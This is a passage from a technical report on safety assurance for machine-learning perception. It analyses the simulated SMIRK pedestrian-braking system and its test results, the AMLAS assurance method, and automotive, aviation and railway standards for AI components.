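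TaxiNet also covers only part of taxiing. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) calls autonomous taxiing an unsolved problem and notes that TaxiNet gives the aircraft's offset from the centreline but not its location on the airport. Without that location, an aircraft could follow the centreline and still miss its turn.

### SMIRK: braking for one pedestrian

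SMIRK is a complete but very restricted emergency braking system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues developed it with Swedish industry as an open example of a safety case for machine learning (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). It runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

The operational domain of the emergency braking system is deliberately as small as possible, so that the safety case could be finished. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and green fields on either side. The sun is overhead, the sensors are clean and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing upright or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

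The emergency braking system first uses radar to detect an object and calculate the time to a collision. If this is under four seconds, a small YOLOv5 detector with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the object looks like those in the training images, and simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

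The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, which reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects any object with a reconstruction error above 0.004. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image, but the background hid the differences between objects, so they switched to the contents of the object detector's bounding box. The check was unreliable at close range, and SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 metres.

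These checks exist because SMIRK can cause harm either by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that isn't one, which the developers call ghost braking. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking, which may cause a following car to hit theirs. Rejecting doubtful objects reduces ghost braking but risks ignoring real people.

### Test results and a missed road worker

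Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 new images. The table shows the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
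| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the anomaly check, the detector makes too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the check. With it, SMIRK stays within all four limits. The last limit is looser than the written requirement that at least 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss. SMIRK achieved 97.7%, which meets the limit but falls short of the requirement.

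The anomaly check also affects some pedestrians much more than others. The simulator offers only eight pedestrian figures, and the test images show three that were not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The check added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the worker, all within 50 metres. The three figures appear about equally often, so roughly 29,000 images show the worker at that distance. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of them, although the limit for all pedestrians together is 7%.

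Borg and colleagues identified children as the most difficult group and confirmed that SMIRK met the limits for them, but they did not report a similar check for the worker. The anomaly detector is supposed to reject objects that don't resemble the training images, and apparently did so here. SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it. Road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet on a country road.

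Some of the counted errors would not be hazards. A detection counts as false if its box overlaps the true box too little, even if it contains part of a real pedestrian and braking would be right. Most of the remaining false detections within 80 metres were of this kind.

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues simulated 25 encounters with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child, occurred at least once. In all 25, SMIRK braked as soon as the four-second threshold allowed, and it avoided a collision in 23. It also braked in 25 repeats with small random changes and never braked for simple shapes such as cubes and cones.

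In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and SMIRK cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to brake. Full braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second, but it hit the pedestrian at 15.99. Borg and colleagues don't explain why. The cause may lie in the simulated radar or brakes rather than in the detector, and a test on single images can't reveal that kind of problem.

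Borg and colleagues acknowledge many other limitations. The simulated scenes barely vary apart from moving clouds, and the only objects other than pedestrians are basic shapes, so SMIRK has never been tested on distinguishing a person from a deer or a signpost. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The detector is also less accurate when a pedestrian is partly outside the picture.

### What AMLAS requires of data

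Borg and colleagues organised the safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and a problem in a later stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

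| Stage | What developers have to establish | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the vehicle's safety requires of the component | Brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets that reflect this need | Limits on missed and false detections |
| 3. Data | Data that suit those targets | 185 gigabytes of simulated images and labels, in three separate sets |
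| 4. Learning | A justified choice of model and training | A standard YOLOv5 network |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets the targets on new data | Tests by independent engineers |
| 6. Deployment | That the complete system meets the original need | Simulated encounters |

AMLAS requires the data in the third stage to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data match the place where the system will be used and the equipment it will use. In an example by Paterson and colleagues, a developer who wants to use German road images for a car that will drive in Britain has to remove signs that don't exist in Britain and show that the camera that took the images is comparable to the car's. SMIRK's images come from the same simulated camera that the system uses, so they are relevant to the simulator. A new argument would be needed to show that they are relevant to a real car.

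Data are complete if they cover the conditions in the operational domain, including difficult combinations such as fog with low light. SMIRK's data could come close to complete only because its domain is so small. Its scripts covered a range of distances, speeds and walking directions, but only three of the eight figures appeared in the training images.

SMIRK's accuracy rules for labels require each bounding box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The simulator draws the boxes automatically, but even these can be questionable. In one image, a single pixel below the visible arm probably made the ground-truth box far larger, so a reasonable detection counted as an error.

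Balanced data include enough examples of each class. SMIRK's pedestrians are 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. Borg and colleagues based these proportions on fatal accidents in Sweden, then adjusted them to include more women. But all the children are boys and all the construction workers are men, because the simulator has no girls or female construction workers.

Results on unrelated simple data would lack the first of these properties, but developers could still use them in the fourth stage, where they justify their choice of model and training method. Paterson and colleagues accept earlier success in a similar context as a reason for choosing a model. A developer could cite experiments on digits when choosing a training method, but would have to explain why the advantage should carry over. The fifth stage would still require tests of the final network on relevant images.

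Verification data must be accurate and relevant, but developers should deliberately include more of the difficult cases. The error rate on such a set is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in use. Estimating that rate requires weighting the results by the operational profile.

AMLAS also accepts formal proofs if developers can show that the mathematical model represents both the network and its operating environment well enough. For TaxiNet, that model includes the generator. An engineer using the closed-loop proof in a safety case would have to justify the generator as carefully as the proof. For a real aircraft, it would not be enough to show that the generator's images are close to simulator images.

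### Standards for cars, aircraft and trains

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) points out that software standards for cars and trains, like those for aviation, usually call for measuring how much of the source code the tests run. One randomly chosen image can run most of a neural network's code, so meeting this requirement proves very little.

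ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian even though no part is broken. It requires developers to test the hazardous situations they know about, then look for new ones and estimate how likely the remaining unknown ones are. SMIRK's developers followed a draft of this standard alongside AMLAS. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI components specifically. It covers the risk that inadequate outputs, development errors or random hardware faults make the vehicle behave unsafely, and gives general guidance on designing systems around such components. AMLAS is among the methods that informed it.

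In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been working on a joint document, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and approving aircraft products that contain AI. They planned to publish it at the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found that it had still not been released in January 2025.

Railways had even less guidance. The software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but doesn't explain how to use or approve it. Thomas and Conrad list safety goals for driverless trains that closely resemble SMIRK's, namely to recognise people and dangerous objects on the track and to avoid unjustified emergency braking. One German research project considers 1% an appropriate limit on how often the system fails when it has to act. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent encounters without a failure. SMIRK had 50 encounters with pedestrians, and 25 of them were variations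 on the other 25.

Comparing the system with a human driver doesn't tell us what limit is acceptable either. According to research that Thomas and Conrad cite, train drivers can prevent only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they see the obstacle too late, so a perception system could match them and still miss most obstacles.

Thomas and Conrad also recommend dividing the operational domain into many small, precisely described parts. Developers would then check that the training data represent each part and test the system in each one separately. For SMIRK, one part could be a construction worker within 50 metres. Testing that part separately would have revealed misses that are not apparent from the overall figure of 3.2%.
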